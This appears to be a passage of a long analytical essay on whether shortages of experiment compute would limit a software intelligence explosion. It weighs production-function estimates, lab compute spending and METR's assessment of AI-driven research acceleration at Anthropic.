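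That higher figure doesn't apply to a single lab that is pulling away, because it describes a field in which labs learn from one another and from universities. A lab far ahead of the others would have to find for itself the ideas it used to get from outside.

The table below divides four of the published efficiency rates by each of three measures of effort. Every cell uses the same method, and r ranges from 0.4 to 11.

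| Yearly growth in efficiency | Lab staff (2.4-fold a year) | Lab staff and compute (3.2-fold) | Research and engineering staff across the sector (1.23-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, 2012–2023) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| 10-fold (all software) | 2.7 | 2.0 | 11.1 |

Some combinations are less sensible than others. For example, a decade of improvements in small models is a poor match for recent hiring at a few companies. But Tadepalli's preferred estimate has a similar mismatch, because the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, the staff figures start in late 2022, and the studies of training go back to 2012. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it is less reliable if progress has recently sped up.

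The middle column, which includes compute, raises the most serious problem for the software-bound view. Labs acquired chips even faster than they hired people, so some of the progress that other estimates credit to researchers may have come from the extra experiments those chips allowed. Including compute lowers r somewhat, but holding compute fixed, as a software intelligence explosion requires, could lower the effective return much further.

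How much further the estimates should fall depends on how much compute contributes to research. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard rule from economics: if a firm spends its money well, an input's share of spending equals its contribution to output. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. If that share stayed constant, doubling the number of researchers on fixed hardware would raise total effort by only about 26 per cent, and the return that matters for self-improvement would be a third of r. Even the estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to about 0.6. This correction is much larger than Forethought's, which roughly halved its range. Staff and compute grew together throughout the historical record, so it can't be used to determine which correction is closer.

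### Experiments that would separate labour from compute

The direct solution is to vary labour and experiment compute on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs give research teams random amounts of each, then compare how much progress the teams make. Some teams would have many researchers and few chips. That combination is rare in the historical record, but a software intelligence explosion would produce it on a huge scale.

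Such an experiment would be disruptive, since it would deliberately leave some researchers short of compute. A less disruptive version would vary the amount of AI labour rather than the number of people. This is arguably a better test, because AI labour is what would grow during an explosion. However, the result would depend on the models used, so a lab would have to repeat the experiment as they improved.

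The cheapest proposed method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A manager might expect 30 per cent more progress from either change alone. If the gains multiplied, doubling both would bring 69 per cent more. A manager who expects doubling both to double progress thinks that the two inputs depend heavily on each other, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips. The answers would be opinions, and engineers may already be overestimating how much AI helps them, but managers who divide a budget between salaries and chips have had to think about the question.

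An experiment inside a lab would also have to include models of several sizes. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether useful experiments need more compute as the final training runs get larger. If they do, a trial with small models would make compute look less important than it is at the frontier.

METR ran a small test of what extra spending on AI labour achieves. It set an AI agent to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible, and compared the agent with human contributors, whose labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed gained. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while spending on people continued to produce gains for longer. The agent's results come from a single run on one task, and its costs include chips for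 experiments as well as for running the agent, so the test doesn't separate the effect of labour from that of compute.

Labs already have much of the missing evidence in their accounts, so collecting it would not require an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend on running AI for their own research, and very little on the compute used to train models since 2024. With those figures, outsiders could estimate recent efficiency growth directly. Tadepalli calculates that this growth rate is the most useful single thing to know.

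## Can a shortage of compute for experiments stop the speedup?

Researchers can't reliably tell whether a change to a language model will improve it until they test it, and many changes that look sensible turn out to do nothing. As Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers need chips to find out which ideas are good, but the chips are no use until somebody has an idea to test.

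The compute-bottleneck objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI progress depends on experiments, which need compute. On this view, once automated researchers waste hardly any experiments, a lab with a fixed number of chips can't speed up any further, and its progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

### Where research compute goes

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training runs of released models.

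The $5 billion combines a reported $3 billion for training with an assumed $2 billion for research. News reports put research at $1 billion a year, with the cost spread over several years, and Epoch AI guessed that "several" meant two. It also estimated how many chips OpenAI used for its largest model, GPT-4.5, and for how long. These guesses could be well off without changing the conclusion. At the top of Epoch AI's ranges (100,000 chips for 165 days at $3 an hour each), GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the total.

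Two smaller Chinese companies published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares them with OpenAI.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
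| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video models, whose training costs are uncertain. Without them, it falls to about 12 per cent.

Experiments account for only part of the remaining 80 to 90 per cent of spending, which also covers generating training data and training models that the companies never released. Research also accounts for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during research than during a final training run.

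Newer figures for Anthropic fit the same pattern. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Anthropic has also said that most of its frontier models took no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to a pseudonymous writer (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). At the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, a run of that size costs roughly $250 million. Anthropic's research compute budget for those six months would have paid for at least seventeen such runs, though its largest models may have taken more than 10^26 operations.

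Heavy spending on experiments shows that labs value them, but not how far extra researchers could make up for running fewer experiments. Firms also spend heavily on things they could partly replace.

### The speed limit

Economists describe how well one input replaces another with the constant-elasticity production function. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

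Y = [α · K^ρ + (1−α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. Davidson sets α (alpha), the weight on compute, at 0.5, so one per cent more of either input raises the pace by half a per cent. The exponent ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ = 1/(1−ρ). σ is 1 when ρ is 0 and below 1 when ρ is negative.

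To find the speed limit, keep K at 1 and let L grow without end. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because a huge number raised to a negative power is tiny. The labour term vanishes and leaves

maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, this is 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −1, progress can never run at more than twice today's pace, no matter how many AI researchers the lab has or how clever they are. The table gives the pace, as a multiple of today's, for several values of ρ.

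| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

There is no limit when σ is above 1 either.

By these numbers, a lab with a thousand times the research labour of a rival with similar chips would progress 32 times as fast if σ is 1, but less than five times as fast if σ is 0.71. With only ten times the labour, most of the rows give similar speeds. A lab that had automated enough work to multiply its labour tenfold therefore couldn't tell from its own pace whether a limit was close or very far off.

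Researchers at Epoch AI made the objection in this form, using an elasticity of 0.7 that the economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated for US manufacturing in 2014. That elasticity corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a limit of about six times today's pace. According to Davidson, economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

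The limit is sensitive to the assumption of equal weights, which is made for convenience. If compute's weight is instead two-thirds, its estimated share of research spending, the limit at ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 7.6. The limit also falls if researchers get in each other's way. With equal weights and λ = 0.6, it drops from 32 to 8.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* combines this function with the growth equation to find the conditions under which progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

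| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for lasting acceleration | In terms of r |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | r above 1 |
| σ = 1 | (1−α)λ > β | r above 1/(1−α) |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | No positive r is enough |

At σ = 1, r has to exceed 2 if the weights are equal, or 3 if compute's weight is two-thirds. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so acceleration could last only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

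### An estimate from the labs themselves

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for AI labs. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method uses prices. When staff become expensive relative to compute, a lab that keeps its costs down shifts towards compute, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

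ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to the wage. If σ is 2, the lab buys four times as much compute per employee, and compute's share of its budget rises. If σ is 0.5, the lab buys only 41 per cent more compute per employee, and compute's share of the budget falls.

Over the period, compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and labs bought much more of it. From the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Taken at face value, this estimate means labour can replace compute well enough that a shortage of compute would set no upper limit on the speedup.

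They then changed one assumption and treated the relevant input as the number of experiments close in size to the lab's largest training runs, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ became −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows with them.

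A hypothetical example shows why the answers are opposite. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment at 1 per cent of the largest size then costs ten times as much as before. If the lab now spends a bigger share of its budget on compute, its accounts don't show whether it is buying more compute because compute became cheaper and can replace staff, or paying more for experiments because they became more expensive and staff can't replace them.

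Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data.

| Data used | σ with total compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for outside influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

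The near-frontier figure stays close to zero or below it. The figure for total compute depends on how prices are calculated, and one method brings it just below 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a speed limit of roughly 300 times today's pace. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 can't be ruled out there either.

Labs don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. An error in this ratio would not bias their estimate of σ if it were the same factor throughout, but it would if the true ratio changed over time. The one-third figure is itself doubtful, since Epoch AI's breakdown shows that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs.

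This assumption is the most serious problem with the near-frontier estimate. It holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the estimate is meant to show what role that number plays. The regression also uses training compute to explain a figure calculated from training compute, so its very close fit (it accounts for 98 per cent of the variation) is little evidence in its favour.

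The other inputs are also rough. Headcounts include people who do no research. Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. The model also treats all researchers as equally good, so it can't show what smarter or faster researchers would achieve with the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. If total compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but it reversed the result. This supports the near-frontier version, although the total-compute version has better data. Much therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be to give a useful result.

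### Replies to the objection

Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck but thinks the manufacturing figures greatly exaggerate it. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. They usually cover short periods, and estimates over longer periods are closer to ρ = 0, perhaps because firms invent methods that make better use of whatever is abundant. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

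These are good reasons to give the factory figures little weight, but weaker reasons to believe that the true ρ is close to 0. AI research could also be harder to reorganise than a factory, because new ways of doing research need testing too, and some of those tests require chips.

Another reply is that abundant researchers could get more out of each experiment, for instance by stopping unpromising runs early. Davidson cites a survey in which the forecaster Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as a lab's best rather than its median. The median answer was six times. Even that improvement, which stays within the range of human talent, would exceed the limit of 5.7 implied by ρ = −0.4. But eight people's guesses are weak evidence, and a real lab is already better than a team of median employees, so it would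 gain less. Large gains up to the level of the best humans also don't guarantee large gains beyond it, since a lab can remove wasted experiments only once.

Labs could also run smaller experiments. Suppose a final training run costs $500 million, and the lab has $4.5 billion for tests. If a useful test needs 1 per cent of the final run's compute, the lab can afford 900. If 0.1 per cent is enough, it can afford 9,000 on the same chips. AI researchers who were better at predicting how large models will perform from tests on small ones would therefore let the lab run more useful tests, as new chips would. This works until the tests are too small to provide any information about the final model.

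Davidson's most important reply is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many tests on models of a given capability. In the production function above, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever σ is, so the condition for lasting acceleration is again r > 1, even if labour is a very poor substitute for experiments. This holds only if the same improvements reduce the compute needed both to run research models and to train test models, which may not happen.

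This reply does not answer the near-frontier version of the objection. If a lab uses each gain in efficiency to build a more capable model, and useful experiments require models of nearly the same capability, then the lab can run no more of them than before. Davidson responds that if near-frontier experiments were a bottleneck, software progress should already have slowed. The number of these experiments that the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips, yet he thinks progress has not slowed. However, the number of researchers rose steeply over the same years, which may have hidden a growing shortage of experiments.

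A lab could also avoid the problem for a while by steadily reducing the compute needed to train a model of today's quality. Tests at full size would then need less compute too. The lab could later use the accumulated efficiency gains to train one much larger model, but methods developed on models that took little compute might not work on one that takes far more.

Finally, Davidson points out that a shortage of compute stops progress only if every good route to better AI needs a lot of it. If new architectures require huge experiments, a lab could turn to better training data or better tools for existing models. But a route that needs little compute may stop producing gains early, as work on kernels does once the code is nearly perfect.

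Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. He bases this largely on his sense, after talking to AI researchers, that a speed limit below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit. In the table of speeds, a thousand times the labour gives a pace of 10 at one end of his range and 32 at the other, which seems to conflict with his argument that values within the range make little difference in the early stages of an explosion.

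He gives a software intelligence explosion a 10 to 40 per cent chance despite compute bottlenecks. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold efficiency gain from software alone in less than a year. That takes about 17 doublings, or one every three weeks. If efficiency now doubles every six to nine months, progress would have to average about eight to twelve times its present pace. That pace is impossible at ρ = −0.4, and at ρ = −0.2 it would take roughly 300 to 2,000 times today's research labour, even if ideas got no harder to find.

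### Is today's mix of researchers and chips balanced?

All these limits are multiples of today's pace, and the formula treats today's combination of labour and compute as balanced. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that nothing in the formula justifies this starting point. He imagined a company with a modern lab's chips but only one employee, Bob, who has average ability and thinks ten times more slowly than other people. Bob could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would progress only a few times faster than he does, but real labs already exceed that limit by a wide margin.

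Davidson replied that the starting point isn't arbitrary. Labs pay very high salaries for top researchers and compete for chips, so more of either must be valuable. In Bob's company, more chips would be nearly worthless because he couldn't use those he already had. What the company was willing to buy would show that labour was the bottleneck.

Greenblatt also argued from history, estimating that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in thirteen years, while research labour had grown a thousandfold or perhaps ten-thousandfold. If the two were poor substitutes, such uneven growth should have left labs with chips they could hardly use and led them to spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Instead, that share grew. Davidson found this a convincing argument against the simple formula, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2.

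This argument is weaker against the near-frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown as sharply. Labs have to buy more chips every year just to keep that number steady.

Greenblatt tested that version differently. He considered a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He guessed that it might progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, staff who were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best researcher, should bring a similar speed-up. It would be an odd coincidence if the returns to better researchers ran out exactly at the level humans have reached. Davidson considered this the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one. Defenders of that version can answer that the slow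 company would have more chips than it could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more.

In Greenblatt's model, which Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is the σ = 1 case, with slightly more weight on labour than on compute. A shortage of compute doesn't cap the speed of progress in this model, but it can still prevent an explosion. Ten times the labour on fixed hardware makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast, and lasting acceleration requires an r above 1.8 rather than 1.

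### Discoveries that small experiments miss

The replies about running smaller experiments and using less compute for each one both depend on small models showing what will happen in large ones, which they sometimes can't do. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while it relates words to one another. When the method appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a major problem, and its benefits weren't obvious. It became important in many later systems because large models run short of memory.

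A good researcher might have foreseen this benefit, since anyone can calculate a model's memory use without training it. But researchers usually have to train models to find out how a change affects how well they learn. They can train models of several small sizes and extend the trend, but the trend may not hold at the size that matters.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI suggests that a large part of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of such discoveries, whose benefits grow with training compute. If future gains are similar, a lab with millions of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips could generate a huge number of ideas and still have to wait for the few large runs that show which ones work. But Epoch AI also thinks that better data may explain most software progress, and the experiments needed to improve data could be quite different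 in size.

No leading lab has a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's spending on compute grows about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In the production function, the speed limit rises in proportion to compute. At ρ = −0.4, a lab with four times today's experiment compute could reach about 23 times today's pace instead of about 6, provided that useful experiments had not also become larger. METR examined Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. With compute growing that fast, a shortage of experiments might not show up even if labour and compute are poor substitutes.

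## Is research inside a leading lab already speeding up, and what is the cause?

Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, according to the central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also attributes most of the speedup to AI. But Anthropic was buying chips and hiring people throughout the period, so the speedup doesn't by itself show that research is software-bound.

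### What METR measured

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

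The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

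METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it can't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that is easy to grade, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic gave a similar estimate in its public risk report in August, which said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

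Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, the figure that mattered most in Tadepalli's simulation. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck stands in the way of further acceleration, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

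### A faster trend, a single jump or a late start

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a new class above Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic put it almost six AECI points above the earlier trend, a gain that would have taken about five months at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above that trend.

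If Mythos was better simply because Anthropic trained a much larger model, later models might go back to improving at the old rate. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, considers this explanation, but its rough guess at the model's training compute, about 10^27 operations, is close to the long-run trend. It also reports an estimated acceleration of 1.86-fold or 4.28-fold, depending on where the break in the trend is placed, and says that Anthropic credited the jump to human work.

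The jump may have been smaller than it looked, according to the same analysis, which cites the writer Ramez Naam. Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, in which case its own index would exaggerate their progress compared with Epoch AI's independent tests. METR has suggested that Anthropic tunes its models less than its rivals do, which would be evidence against this. The published scores aren't enough to determine whether the index exaggerates progress.

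The unreleased models make a pure jump less likely. Mowshowitz argues that they don't fit a single step at Mythos with no other change of pace, though anyone who saw only the public models could reasonably read the data that way. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart with both a jump and a new slope, and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one fit quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start helping researchers raised the multiple to 1.69. If this fit is right, Anthropic did speed up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

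A change in training methods could also have produced the faster slope. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier 90 per cent acceleration across the whole frontier to April 2024. That was roughly when labs began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. After METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models accounted for the earlier acceleration and that Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. On this account, each lab sped up once, by a factor of about two. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

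If so, one lab caught up using a method that another had used first, and the episode is not evidence of self-improvement. METR partly agrees about the timing, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its case that AI had become the main cause by October 2026 rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Future scores should help separate the two explanations. After a late gain from reasoning training, Anthropic would keep improving steadily at its new rate, whereas growing help from AI should make it speed up again, and OpenAI too.

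### AI or extra chips?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted another's "favored interpretation", disclosing only that it was a "non-AI factor".

METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the compute used for Anthropic's final training runs, which would be the simplest hardware explanation. Faster growth in experiment compute could still be the cause, because a lab can carry out many more trial runs while its final runs keep growing at their old rate.

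Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to do that, because each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable when AI lets researchers write and test code faster. METR's interviews fit this argument. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more. Another described staff as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

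The calculation starts from Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Here the value of one more chip depends only on the ratio of labour to chips. If AI makes each researcher K times as productive, and chips cost the same as before, the lab should use K times as many chips for experiments as it otherwise would have. The pace of software progress then rises by a factor of

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

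Suppose the pace has doubled, and METR is right to attribute a fifth of the acceleration to other causes, such as hiring. Because the contributions multiply, those other causes supply a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15. AI and the chips bought to match it supply the remaining 2^0.8, so K is 1.74. Higher productivity alone makes progress 1.74^0.55 = 1.36 times as fast, and the extra chips make it 1.74^0.45 = 1.28 times as fast. AI therefore accounts for 44 per cent of the doubling, compute for 36 per cent and everything else for 20 per cent.

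The split changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Extra experiment compute | Exponent on labour | AI's share | Compute's share | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Compute doubles when labour rises eightfold | 0.55 | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Compute rises as much as labour | 0.55 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Compute rises as much as labour | 0.33 | 27% | 53% | 20% |

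The second row shows roughly what a sensible lab would do if the cost of an additional chip rose 2.5-fold each time the lab doubled its experiment compute. Tadepalli accepts that extra chips probably get more expensive, because a lab has to buy them or take them from training and customers, but doubts that the cost rises so steeply. The last row gives compute a weight of two-thirds, its estimated share of research spending.

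The main weakness of the argument is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, but to explain an acceleration, experiment compute must have grown faster after October 2025 than before. Growth at the same rate would only have helped to keep up the old pace. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work, which might have given some indication, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through.

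Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the extra chips as part of AI's contribution, since researchers would have had much less use for them without AI. That is a defensible way to describe the cause of the speedup, but it is less helpful for working out whether one lab could pull away, because rivals may be able to get only the chips or only the AI. In the worked example, a lab with both Anthropic's AI and the extra chips would progress twice as fast as before. A lab with only the AI would progress 1.56 times as fast, and a lab with only the chips 1.47 times as fast.

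Tadepalli accepts METR's finding that compute for experiments will not be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, reasoning that Anthropic can add more.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, and training compute did not accelerate. To double the total, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of the earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra's estimate ranges from two to three times.

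If labour and experiment compute matter about equally to finding better algorithms, and compute stays on its old path, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, so a two- to threefold increase in progress requires about four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate for today to perhaps tenfold, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

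Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls would also no longer match Cotra's estimate if Tadepalli is right about the chips. If Anthropic increased experiment compute in step with labour, a two- to threefold rise in labour would have been enough at the start.

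There are good reasons to distrust what staff say about their own productivity. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that a survey of Anthropic employees gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt proposed a stricter reading of the engineers' earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Under this reading, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for every technical employee working four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Greenblatt considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

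Counts of code are precise but measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), argued that the figure still implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive, even though some of the code may add nothing to research. He guessed that research as a whole would run twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula gives almost the same answer on fixed compute, because 3.5^0.55 is about 1.99.

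METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised trial that doesn't rely on self-reports or counts of code. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model fine-tuning script run faster, some using Claude Fable 5 and others the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The trial compared two AI models, so the benefit over working without AI could be larger.

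This is the clearest evidence that better AI makes research labour more productive. It is weaker evidence about a lab's overall pace, because only active human work was timed and a researcher at a lab may have to wait days for a large experiment. The task also involved optimising a single number, and Lambert expects AI agents to do that kind of work well.

Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. AI of this kind makes it easier to try an idea, but doesn't make the idea much more likely to work. A lab that uses it heavily will probably want to run more experiments and so need more compute.

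Researchers can use public records to check for a speed-up without a company's permission, as two studies listed among METR's *Notes* do. In one, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at the dates of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate. The other sorted contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun by whether they came from people or AI agents. A rising rate of discovery in such records would be hard to dismiss as a quirk of one company's benchmarks, but it would not show whether the discoverers had used more AI labour or more computing time. NanoGPT also needs only small training runs, so it can show how much AI labour can achieve when experiments need little compute, but not what happens at the scale where a shortage of compute would matter most.

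### Will the speedup compound?

Cotra warns that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The published scores are too few and too noisy to show compounding. A single change to a new, steady rate fits them about as well as a rate that is still rising. In a post, dprkay guesses that Anthropic's acceleration was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently. That would suggest compounding, but dprkay acknowledges that the pattern may be noise.

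Compounding would need more compute for running AI as well as for experiments. By dprkay's reading of a chart OpenAI published, the company's researcher at the 90th percentile for spending on AI used about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks a few more doublings would make it unaffordable. More efficient models would ease the problem by doing the same work with fewer chips.

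METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The speedup so far has therefore come mainly from AI helping human researchers at a company that was also adding staff and chips, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to continue without more of either.

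## How much room is left for better algorithms?

A software lead can grow only while there are better algorithms left to find. Suppose the best possible algorithms are a hundred times as efficient as today's. Once the leader has found them all, only more chips can improve its systems. Its rivals are still improving their algorithms, so its capability lead shrinks, and it disappears once they have found the same ones, provided they have similar hardware. If the best possible algorithms are a trillion times as efficient as today's, the leader could keep finding better ones and stay far ahead for as long as its lead matters.

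### Theoretical and practical limits

Some limits apply to every algorithm. A given set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs in a year, so one of them must be the best at any particular task. For simple tasks, mathematicians can work out how good the best program can be. For example, any program that sorts a million numbers by comparing them two at a time needs at least 18 million comparisons in the worst case. Nobody has a bound like that for AI research, so we know there is a limit but not where it is.

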